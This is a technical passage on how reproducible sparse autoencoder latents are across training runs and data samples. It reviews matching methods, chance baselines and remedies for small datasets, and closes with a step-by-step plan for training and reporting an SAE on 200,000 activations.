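| A3 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

B2 is the nearest neighbour of both A2 and A3 in the first SAE, so matching each latent to its nearest neighbour would use B2 twice. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 would give a total of $0.95 + 0.80 + 0.15 = 1.90$. Hungarian matching instead pairs A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of $0.95 + 0.75 + 0.78 = 2.48$. The average is 0.83, and all three pairs exceed 0.7, a common threshold for a match.

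Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match encoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the encoder matching in the example gave the same pairs, with cosines of 0.88, 0.72 and 0.55, A3 would fail and the other two latents would count as shared.

For large dictionaries, matching each latent to its nearest neighbour takes much less compute than one-to-one matching and usually gives nearly the same answer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by about 98%. One-to-one matching is still safer for small or badly trained SAEs, where many latents may be near-copies of each other.

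### What random directions would score

An average cosine needs to be compared with a chance baseline, because even unrelated dictionaries contain some similar directions. By the earlier calculation for structureless noise, the closest of $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$ with a given direction. For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions this baseline is 0.09, and a more exact calculation gives 0.08. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a baseline that came within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. For SAEs on a small arithmetic transformer with 128 dimensions, it was about 0.30. An average cosine of 0.30 would therefore be strong evidence of similarity between the larger dictionaries, but not between those from the arithmetic transformer.

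The share of latents with a cosine above 0.7 hardly needs correcting for chance, since random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high. But uniformly random directions can understate chance overlap. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and two dictionaries can overlap simply because both follow that pattern. Drawing the random directions with the same covariance as the activations, or repeating the whole procedure on shuffled activations, gives a fairer comparison.

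### More data brings more matches

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues measured how matching depends on the amount of data. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations, and compared each result with a reference SAE trained on the whole stream. For two of the designs, they report the share of latents that met the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose:

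| Network and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction changed much less than strict matches, which rose thirteenfold between 5 and 50 million activations. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$ on Gemma recovered 97.9% of the network's prediction loss with 5 million activations, 98.5% with 50 million and 98.7% with 500 million. Loss recovered is a lenient score, though, and the unrecovered part was about 60% larger at 5 million than in the 500-million reference.

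The dictionaries fitted to 5 million activations bore some relation to the reference. The matched decoder directions for Gemma's BatchTopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.454, more than five times the random baseline. The encoder and decoder matchings also gave the same counterpart for 66.6% of latents, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as an early sign of recognisable correspondence. This agreement is weaker evidence than the cosine, because the two matchings would agree on every latent, even for unrelated dictionaries, if each latent's encoder direction were identical to its decoder direction. Many training programs start SAEs in that state.

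It is unclear whether the small runs had too few activations or too few updates. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each selected activation once. But their appendix gives a batch size of 2,048, at which one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 updates and one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. Reaching the larger number of updates with 5 million activations would have required either batches of about 20 activations or using each activation about 100 times.

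Other details conflict on the number of updates. The appendix says the sparsity penalty increases over 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 updates would have ended before the penalty reached full strength. Yet the ReLU SAEs on Gemma often had almost the same L0 at 5 million activations as at 500 million (83.4 and 84.0 at the strongest penalty), which suggests that it did reach full strength. Until the number of updates is known, the rise in matches can't be attributed to data alone. Matching latents in the repetition experiment of Koriagin and colleagues, where every SAE was trained for the same number of updates, would show whether data alone has this effect.

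The study also lacks a comparison between two reference SAEs with different initializations. If two such SAEs shared only 45% of their latents, a match rate of 28.9% would be well over half of the attainable rate. The runs probably shared an initialization, because in two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues present as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With independent initializations, a given pair would share an index about once in 16,384 cases, or less often in a larger dictionary. A shared initialization tends to raise the match rate, so the true agreement at 5 million may be even lower than the rate in the table.

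Under the conditions of their theorem, a random fraction of the data eventually gives the same directions as all of it. These conditions help explain what can go wrong. The theorem requires near-optimal training, a single best dictionary, and the same design, preprocessing and loss in both runs. It also requires the average loss on each sample to approach the expected loss on new data, for all possible weights at once.

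When the settings are the same, a latent can fail to recur because the sample is too small, because training stopped too far from the best solution, or because several dictionaries are equally good. Collecting more activations directly addresses only the first problem.

### Choosing activations for variety

A researcher who can store only a limited number of activations might try to choose the most varied ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point selection, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma, farthest-point selection chose 5 million activations that were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. Random selection left the average length unchanged.

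Farthest-point selection made reconstruction worse. For the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 80$, loss recovered at 5 million activations fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. But it helped automatic descriptions predict more accurately where latents fire in 79% of the matched comparisons across all networks and designs.

Much of this tradeoff may come from sparsity. With $k = 80$, the SAE trained on randomly selected activations had an L0 of 79.8 when tested, while the one trained on varied activations had an L0 of 50.9. BatchTopK uses a threshold estimated during training, and a threshold that suits activations with unusually large norms is probably too high for ordinary ones. Having fewer active latents makes reconstruction worse, and even under random selection, SAEs with a lower L0 usually had better descriptions in these experiments. Comparing the methods at equal L0 would show whether variety itself has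 any benefit. Ghosh and colleagues don't compare matching results for the two methods, so random selection is the safer choice for now.

### Longer training brings more matches

A flat loss curve can be misleading, because reconstruction can level off long before separate runs learn similar directions. In Liu's experiments on the arithmetic transformer, the directions learned from different starts were no more alike than random ones when the curve flattened. Their average cosine kept rising after that and eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline.

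*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied short runs on stored activations. The similarity of decoder directions stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline even when reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement about when latents were active lagged behind. Decoder similarity also lagged behind reconstruction in SAEs on three Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, larger dictionaries had seemed less reproducible than smaller ones, but with enough training they all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline.

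When two SAEs are trained for many passes on the same small dataset, their latents may agree more because both are getting closer to the network's features, or because both are fitting the same chance patterns in the data more precisely. Comparing SAEs trained on the same half of the data can't distinguish these explanations, so a researcher who extends training should check that agreement also rises between SAEs trained on different halves.

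Restarting dead latents can also create false agreement between runs. In Liu's experiments, the average cosine jumped to 0.888 at pass 10 and then fell below its level in runs without restarts. One likely reason is that restarts in both runs placed latents along the same badly reconstructed activations. It is therefore better to match latents well after the last restart.

### Disagreement with billions of activations

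Many latents fail to recur across runs even when data is plentiful. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the random initialization. Each run had about 244,000 activations per latent, yet two runs shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% matched between two runs.

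Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short groups of letters inside words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the network uses.

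Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their score is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ is the best matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because an average cosine is a softer measure than the share of latents that pass two thresholds. Song and colleagues also studied a different part of the network, used a smaller dictionary and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement.

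They give a theorem under which agreement should be perfect. If every activation is an exact sum of $k$ directions, the SAE reconstructs all of them exactly with $k$ latents, and no two sets of $k$ latent values produce the same activation, then a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations determines the dictionary. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 activations. Their TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true directions with only 50,000, so a close match doesn't require nearly that many. A real SAE with thousands of latents would need an astronomically large number of activations to meet the theorem's conditions, and it can't reconstruct them exactly anyway.

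Their experiments also show that agreement between runs can be low because the SAEs have more latents than there are features. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, its best 80 latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the features, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had found the features but used the surplus latents differently.

On Pythia, agreement rose with firing rate. Latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active latents. Each latent in the rare group would have fired roughly 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens, so ten occurrences are not enough to make a latent reproducible.

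Agreement between runs is a risky way to choose L0. Song and colleagues suggest using it to find the best $k$ because, in their artificial data, it falls when $k$ is too high or too low. But in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, trained on real activations, agreement fell as $k$ rose. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern from $k = 32$ to $k = 80$. Choosing the most reproducible SAE could therefore mean choosing an L0 so low that latents mix several features.

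### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about what the unmatched latents are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same billion activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

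A lack of examples can't explain most of that instability. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or nearly 2 million times in a billion tokens. The unstable share fell as the number of activations increased to 10 billion, but it levelled off near 8%. These latents mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words, and contributed little to reconstruction. Removing a random group of them barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable latents reduced it much more.

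The individual directions changed from run to run, but the space they occupied changed much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well. They argue that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space.

One test used artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the plane itself was partly recoverable.

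The subspace in GPT-2 is much less compact. The unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill evenly) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Any 460-dimensional subspace contains 60% of the squared length of a random direction on average, so a good fit between runs is less surprising than it would be for a plane. The difference in rank may also be partly because there are far fewer unstable latents, and fewer directions fill a space less evenly. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

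Agreement between runs passes one control that description scores fail. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score well.

### Noise or another valid description

Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all held the training data fixed. Their results are therefore weak evidence about sample noise, because latents fitted to chance patterns in the sample would recur across seeds and look stable. This hardly matters with a billion activations, but with 120 transcripts such patterns could be the main source of latents that seem reproducible.

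Two SAEs can learn equally good dictionaries with no matching latents. Suppose part of the activation varies in a plane. One SAE learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.5, so no latents match. Yet the direction at 60° is the sum of those at 0° and 120°, and either SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better.

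If the activations instead lie only along 0°, 120° and 240°, the first SAE needs one active latent to reconstruct each activation and the second needs two. The first dictionary is then the more plausible description of the network's features. A sparsity limit can distinguish between dictionaries that looked equally good, because the first will reconstruct held-out activations better when only one latent may be active.

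Poor optimisation is a third explanation, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond SAEs* that its effect can be large. They generated a million artificial activations in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active in each. When all features were equally common, TopK directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones for 3,072 features. With 12,288 features, the average was only 0.18, barely above the 0.14 expected from random directions, even though each feature occurred about 4,900 times.

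Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best latent values on each activation. They also refitted those values without the sparsity penalty, and penalised similar directions that were active together. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly from the same kind of data, so the failed latents in that test were neither sample noise nor equally valid descriptions.

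In the artificial data, agreement between runs also had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. On real vision and language models, the new method raised agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for latent values, compared with the average of six SAE designs. It is less certain whether the extra agreement on real models reflects better features, because added constraints can make runs more alike without making them right, as would happen if a method always returned the same arbitrary directions.

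For a particular unmatched latent, the three SAEs from the two halves can narrow down the explanation:

| Explanation | Second start, same half | Other half | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the sample | Often matches | No match | Rarely fires on new transcripts, or fires without reducing the error |
| Real but rare feature | Often matches | Sometimes matches | More transcripts raise the match rate across halves |
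| Unfinished training | Usually no match | Usually no match | More updates on the same transcripts raise both match rates |
| One of several valid descriptions | Often no match | Often no match | A few latents from the other SAE can rebuild its direction |

The last check needs its own baseline for how well two latents can rebuild a direction by chance. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best two can rebuild only about 1.3% of the squared length of another random direction. If two latents from another run rebuild 80% of the squared length of an unmatched latent's direction, the runs have almost certainly learned the same structure and divided it differently. The researcher should also confirm on held-out transcripts that the two latents are active where the original one is, because directions can line up without the latents firing together.

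When several descriptions fit the data equally well, the number of latents and the label on each one are arbitrary. A researcher can still report the subspace that the descriptions share and test whether removing all of it changes the network's behaviour.

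## Getting the most from a fixed set of activations

A researcher who can't collect more activations can still restrict what the SAE is able to fit, start from weights trained on more data, or combine several runs. Most experiments on these remedies used tens of millions of activations or more, so they are better evidence of how a remedy changes an SAE than of how much it helps when there are only a few hundred thousand activations.

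### A smaller dictionary

A smaller dictionary leaves an SAE with fewer latents that can store single activations. When data is scarce, shrinking the dictionary can have little effect on reconstruction. In the repetition experiments with a million unique activations, cutting the dictionary from 64,000 latents to 16,000 raised the held-out unexplained variance by 0.006. But a smaller dictionary can't make a rare feature learnable, and if it is too small, its latents merge features.

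*Med-SegLens* (2026) shows both limits in a network that outlines structures in medical images. The latents were broad and hard to interpret at 8 per dimension, and many more were dead at 32, so the researchers chose 16.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses far smaller dictionaries, with 32 or 128 latents, and a statistical procedure that selects the latents related to a known property of the texts. For properties with several categories, the procedure selected nearly all of the 32 latents, but typically a little over 40 of the 128. If the procedure selects almost every latent, the dictionary is probably too small to separate the categories.

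Performance on another task may not reveal the right dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses SAEs to help an image classifier keep recognizing old classes while it learns new ones. Accuracy was nearly flat from 256 to 4,096 latents, although dictionaries that differ so much in size can't all divide the activations into the right features.

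### Stronger sparsity

A heavier L1 penalty makes it less worthwhile to store short residuals, and a smaller $k$ leaves fewer places for latents that fit noise. Stronger sparsity also makes separate runs agree more. The next table gives results from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Unexplained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
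|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81% | 0.3% |

At nearly the same L0, the L1 penalty gave much more reproducible latents than TopK but left about 50% more variance unexplained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an even stronger effect of sparsity. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none were at $k = 256$.

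The GPT-2 runs all used the same activations, so they can't show whether sparsity also reduces overfitting. Stronger sparsity can merge features if it makes L0 too low. It also leaves less data for learning each latent's direction, because halving $k$ halves the average number of times a latent fires.

### Tied weights and weight penalties

Tying the weights means using each latent's decoder direction as its encoder weights too. This halves the parameters, from 12.6 million to 6.3 million for 8,192 latents in 768 dimensions. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) ties the weights of an SAE for image embeddings, and *Beyond Top Words* (2026) does the same for an SAE that finds topics in collections of 12,561 to 46,985 documents. Neither example shows that tying the weights prevents overfitting.

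A simple calculation suggests that tying does little to prevent latents from storing individual activations. Suppose a tied latent points along a residual of length $\|r\|$ and fires above a threshold $t$. Its value on the stored activation is $\|r\| - t$, which leaves a squared error of $t^2$. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, the residual was almost 26 standard deviations long. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the latent would almost never fire on random activations but would still remove 96% of the stored activation's error.

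Tying also makes overlapping features harder to separate. If directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ have a cosine of 0.5, an encoder vector proportional to $w_1 - 0.5w_2$ does not respond to the second feature. A tied encoder must use $w_1$, which responds to the second feature at half strength.

*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent must have a dot product of 1. Training adjusts a free vector $a$ and the decoder vector $u$, and computes the encoder vector as

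$$v = a + \frac{1 - u\cdot a}{\|u\|^2}\,u.$$

This removes only about one of each latent's 1,536 free parameters in a 768-dimensional layer, so any benefit must come from easier optimisation rather than a smaller capacity to memorise.

A penalty on the size of the weights looks more promising, because it costs a latent the same amount however often the latent fires. Suppose the penalty adds $\mu\|w\|^2$ to the average loss for an encoder vector $w$. A latent that fires on $n$ of $N$ activations and saves a squared error of $s^2$ each time is worth keeping only if

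$$n > \frac{\mu N\|w\|^2}{s^2}.$$

The penalty therefore works like a minimum on the number of firings. It discourages data-point latents, but also latents for real features that are equally rare.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested weight penalties on TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. A small squared penalty increased the share of latents common to three random starts and roughly doubled the success rate of steering the model with latents. The average description score hardly changed. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty worked best in SAEs that started with tied weights and kept their decoder directions at length 1. Comparing SAEs trained on different halves of a small dataset would show whether the penalty also reduces overfitting.

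### Noise on the inputs

Another option is to add random noise to each activation and train the SAE to reconstruct the clean version. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, explain why this makes hidden units sparse. Noise moves a unit's input up and down, but the ReLU cuts off the negative side, so the unit's average output rises. If the noise-free input is $\bar z$, the encoder vector is $w$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the rise for a silent unit is

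$$\int_{|\bar z|}^{\infty}(s-|\bar z|)\,p(s)\,ds,$$

where $p$ is a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The rise is largest when the input is near zero. Training reduces it by giving units negative biases, which keep them well below zero most of the time, and by specialising them so that they rise far above zero when they do fire.

In one experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units learned to reconstruct 50,000 image embeddings. Adding more noise left fewer units active on each embedding, without an L1 penalty and without dead units, but it also made reconstruction worse. There were only five embeddings per hidden unit, and sparse activity doesn't rule out that units stored individual images.

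In an appendix to its 2022 report, Conjecture tested noise together with an L1 penalty on artificial data. The researchers hoped the noise would widen the range of penalties that recovered the true features, but they found little interaction between the two. The useful range of noise was narrower than the useful range of penalties, and SAEs trained with noise usually recovered the features slightly less well than those trained with the L1 penalty alone. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, so the test is weak evidence on whether noise stops spare latents from memorising.

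Adding noise to the inputs probably does not stop a sparse autoencoder from storing individual training activations when they have many dimensions. If the noise is half as long as a typical activation of length $R$ in 768 dimensions, its standard deviation along any one direction is only $0.018R$. A stored residual of length $0.4R$ is 22 times as large, so its latent still fires correctly. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about stored training points also concerned an autoencoder trained to remove noise. Input noise therefore adds a sensitive setting and probably helps little. There is better evidence for masking when the activations themselves are noisy.

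### Training on one domain

A narrow collection of text contains fewer features, and each occurs more often, so an SAE may learn them better from the same number of activations. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this idea on medical text. They combined six public datasets into about 195,000 clinical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, all in the same format. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The dictionaries had between 16,384 and about a million latents, with target L0 values from 20 to about 650.

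The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's broad-domain SAEs across all L0 values and recovered more of the network's prediction loss. A linear function of the activation predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests that they missed fewer simple directions. Their automated description scores were also higher. Selected medical latents responded to infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the catalase test for bacteria, while selected Gemma Scope latents responded to the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

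The gain could in principle reflect overfitting, because O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out set. They trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens and drew the examples for the description scores from 49 million tokens of the same collection. They wrote each description from one set of examples and tested it on another, but the SAE had probably trained on both sets. They scored only latents with at least 250 examples, which would exclude data-point latents.

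However, memorised activations can't explain much of the gain. If each latent stored one typical activation, this would remove the error on only 0.03% of the training tokens with 16,384 latents, and about 2% with a million. Latents that learned skewed directions for rare features could contribute too, especially in the largest dictionaries, but the gain also appeared in small dictionaries with about 3,000 activations per latent.

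A more likely problem is that the medical SAEs learned the format of the collection. One dataset of entrance-exam questions, MedMCQA, supplied about 94% of the examples, and every example had the same layout. Learning these regularities would improve reconstruction even on held-out questions from the same source, but not on a doctor's notes. Leaving one of the datasets out of training and testing on it would give a better estimate of how much the SAEs had learned about medicine.

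*Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (2026) gives an example of a test on new sources. The researchers trained TopK SAEs for 40 passes on satellite-image embeddings from one region at a time, and kept each dictionary fixed when they applied it elsewhere. One latent from the Iowa dictionary was the best single indicator of corn on 99 of 100 map tiles across the Corn Belt, and another was the best single indicator of soy on 96.

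### Adapting an SAE trained on broad data

If a public SAE exists for the right layer, using it unchanged takes the least compute. None of its weights depend on the small dataset, so every activation in the set can serve as held-out data. However, it may miss features that are rare in its training text.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, add those features with a second, smaller SAE. They freeze the original and train the second to predict its error from the same activation:

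$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \hat{e}.$$

The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active at a time, and no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire. The table compares this method with others on United Nations debates, using activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | Unexplained variance, general text | Unexplained variance, debates | L0, debates |
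|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.281 | 0.307 | 56 |
| Second SAE on the error | 0.281 | 0.226 | 61 |
| 1,024 new latents in the original SAE | 0.284 | 0.226 | 64 |
| Copying in the latents that fine-tuning changed most | 0.281 | 0.297 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 0.485 | 0.150 | 50 |

Fine-tuning every weight reconstructed the debates best, with the fewest active latents. Its poor result on general text doesn't matter to someone who studies only the debates. But each method used a billion training tokens per domain. With a few hundred thousand tokens, fine-tuning every weight would give the SAE the most freedom to fit noise in the sample, while the second SAE has far fewer weights to adjust.

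The second SAE also needs substantial training. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%. (The threshold is 50 million in one of the paper's captions.) Fewer tokens also meant less training, so repeated passes over the same data might avoid some of this harm. A much smaller second dictionary would also help. With 128 latents and 160,000 training activations, it would have 1,250 activations per latent, the ratio at which repetition was nearly as good as new data in the 2026 experiments.

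*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adapts a pretrained SAE by changing only its decoder. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, stays fixed, so the SAE can't assign a new latent to a single activation. However, the decoder directions of latents that fire only a few times can still shift towards noise. The paper also limits some training sets to 900 activations per position and uses 16 latents per dimension. With that ratio, an SAE trained from scratch on 900 activations would have more latents than activations in any layer wider than 56 dimensions.

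### Stopping early

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. It needs no extra training runs and limits how closely the SAE can fit the sample, but it can end training too soon, because directions can keep improving after the loss has settled. In the noise experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained until the fraction of active units stopped changing, which happened after both training and test losses had levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues also warn against stopping a second SAE based on its domain scores alone, since it may still be damaging reconstruction of general text.

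Researchers have good reason to stop training when validation loss rises, but not when it is flat. While it is flat, they can compare checkpoints of two SAEs trained on different halves of the data and continue as long as the SAEs' latents are becoming more alike.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run can also look worse than it should, because the learning rate is still high and the weights are fluctuating. After choosing a stopping point, the researcher should start a new run in which the learning rate falls to zero by that step.

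### Combining several runs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging trains them from different random starts and averages their reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries and dividing every latent value by eight. Boosting trains each SAE on the error left by the previous ones and adds the reconstructions. They trained on 800 million tokens, measured reconstruction on 7 million held-out tokens, and compared each ensemble with one SAE of the same total size. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

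| Method | Unexplained variance | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.052 | 0.27 |
| Naive bagging | 0.026 | 0.63 |
| Boosting | 0.005 | 0.58 |

Agreement here is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest match in any of four other runs. The large SAE's low agreement may be partly due to its high L0, which Gadgil and colleagues set to be comparable with the whole ensemble's. Naive bagging requires extra computation and produces many near-copies of the same latent, which inflate any count of features.

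Neither method removes sample noise, because all eight SAEs train on the same activations. Gadgil and colleagues did not resample the data because it would have been impractical at their scale. With a few hundred transcripts, each SAE can easily train on a different random sample of them. Boosting is riskier on a small set, because each SAE trains on the error left by the earlier ones, and noise makes up a growing share of that error.

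An alternative is to keep only the latents that recur across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools latents from several runs, removes near-copies, and initializes a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. For a small dataset, the source runs should use different halves or samples of the transcripts, so that checking which latents recur also tests for sample noise.

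In its 2022 report, Conjecture suggested averaging the most similar directions from different runs. This can cancel differences caused by the random starts, but it adds no data. The tilt formula implies that averaging two matched latents that each learned from half of a feature's firings gives about the same accuracy as one latent that learned from all of them.

### A plan for 200,000 activations

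Suppose a researcher has 200,000 activations of dimension 768, from 200 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, after removing copies and shared openings. A split by transcript gives 160 for training, 20 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. Reasonable dictionary sizes run from half to four times the dimension:

| Latents | Parameters | Training activations per latent | Mean firings per latent at an L0 of 16 |
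|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.6 million | 417 | 6,700 |
| 768 | 1.2 million | 208 | 3,300 |
| 1,536 | 2.4 million | 104 | 1,700 |
| 3,072 | 4.7 million | 52 | 830 |

None of these reaches 1,250 activations per latent, a ratio that would allow only 128 latents. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* used an SAE with 8,192 latents on activations of the same dimension. That many latents would leave fewer than 20 training activations per latent here.

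The checks should come in this order:

1. **Centre the activations with the training mean.** In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a shared offset made up 88–95% of the length of one robot model's activations. With the offset included, no sparsity penalty gave an L0 near the target of 50.
2. **Score any suitable public SAE** on the validation transcripts. If it does as well as a new SAE at the same L0, it is the safer choice.
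3. **Train all four sizes at L0 values of 8, 16 and 32.** Choose the L0 with the overlap measurement of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. At that L0, keep the smallest dictionary whose validation loss is within a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 0.01, of the best.
4. **Train two controls with the chosen settings,** one with a frozen random decoder and one on shuffled activations. With 1,536 latents and an L0 of 16, random directions would capture about 13% of structureless noise.
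5. **Run the matching test with three SAEs** on halves of 80 training transcripts, and repeat the comparison across halves on shuffled activations.
6. **Inspect each latent that matches across halves,** using transcripts from the half its SAE did not train on. Check that it fires there and reduces the error before giving it a label.
7. **Compute the test loss once,** after all choices are final.

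Step 6 uses the other half because 20 test transcripts are too few to judge rare latents. A feature that occurs in 6% of transcripts would appear in only about one of the 20. Even with 80 transcripts in each half, a feature must occur in about one in eight transcripts to appear in ten in each half.

For step 3, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) offers a useful alternative to choosing the penalty by loss alone. It selects the penalty with the best interpretability score on validation data, but only among settings that reconstruct at least as well as a baseline. It then reports test results from three random starts wherever the test labels are public.

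The search for individual features should stop if the trained SAE doesn't beat the frozen random decoder on validation transcripts by more than the uncertainty in the difference, or if latents match across halves no more often than they do on shuffled activations. The SAE might still be useful for prediction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a single latent's accuracy at predicting a known concept changed little between 5 million and 500 million activations, even though the latents themselves changed a great deal. A researcher would need to test any such prediction on held-out transcripts and compare it with a classifier trained directly on the activations.

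If the SAE passes, readers need the following information to judge its features:

- the number of transcripts and activations in each part, and how the researcher removed copies and made the split;
- the SAE design, dictionary size, number of passes and updates, and every setting tried;
- unexplained variance and L0 on the training and test parts, with an interval from resampling transcripts, and the same figures for the random decoder;
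- match rates within one half, across halves and on shuffled activations;
- for each labelled latent, the number of training and unseen transcripts on which it fires, its cosine with its match in the other half, and examples from unseen transcripts, including weak firings;
- the number of latents that the researcher inspected and rejected.
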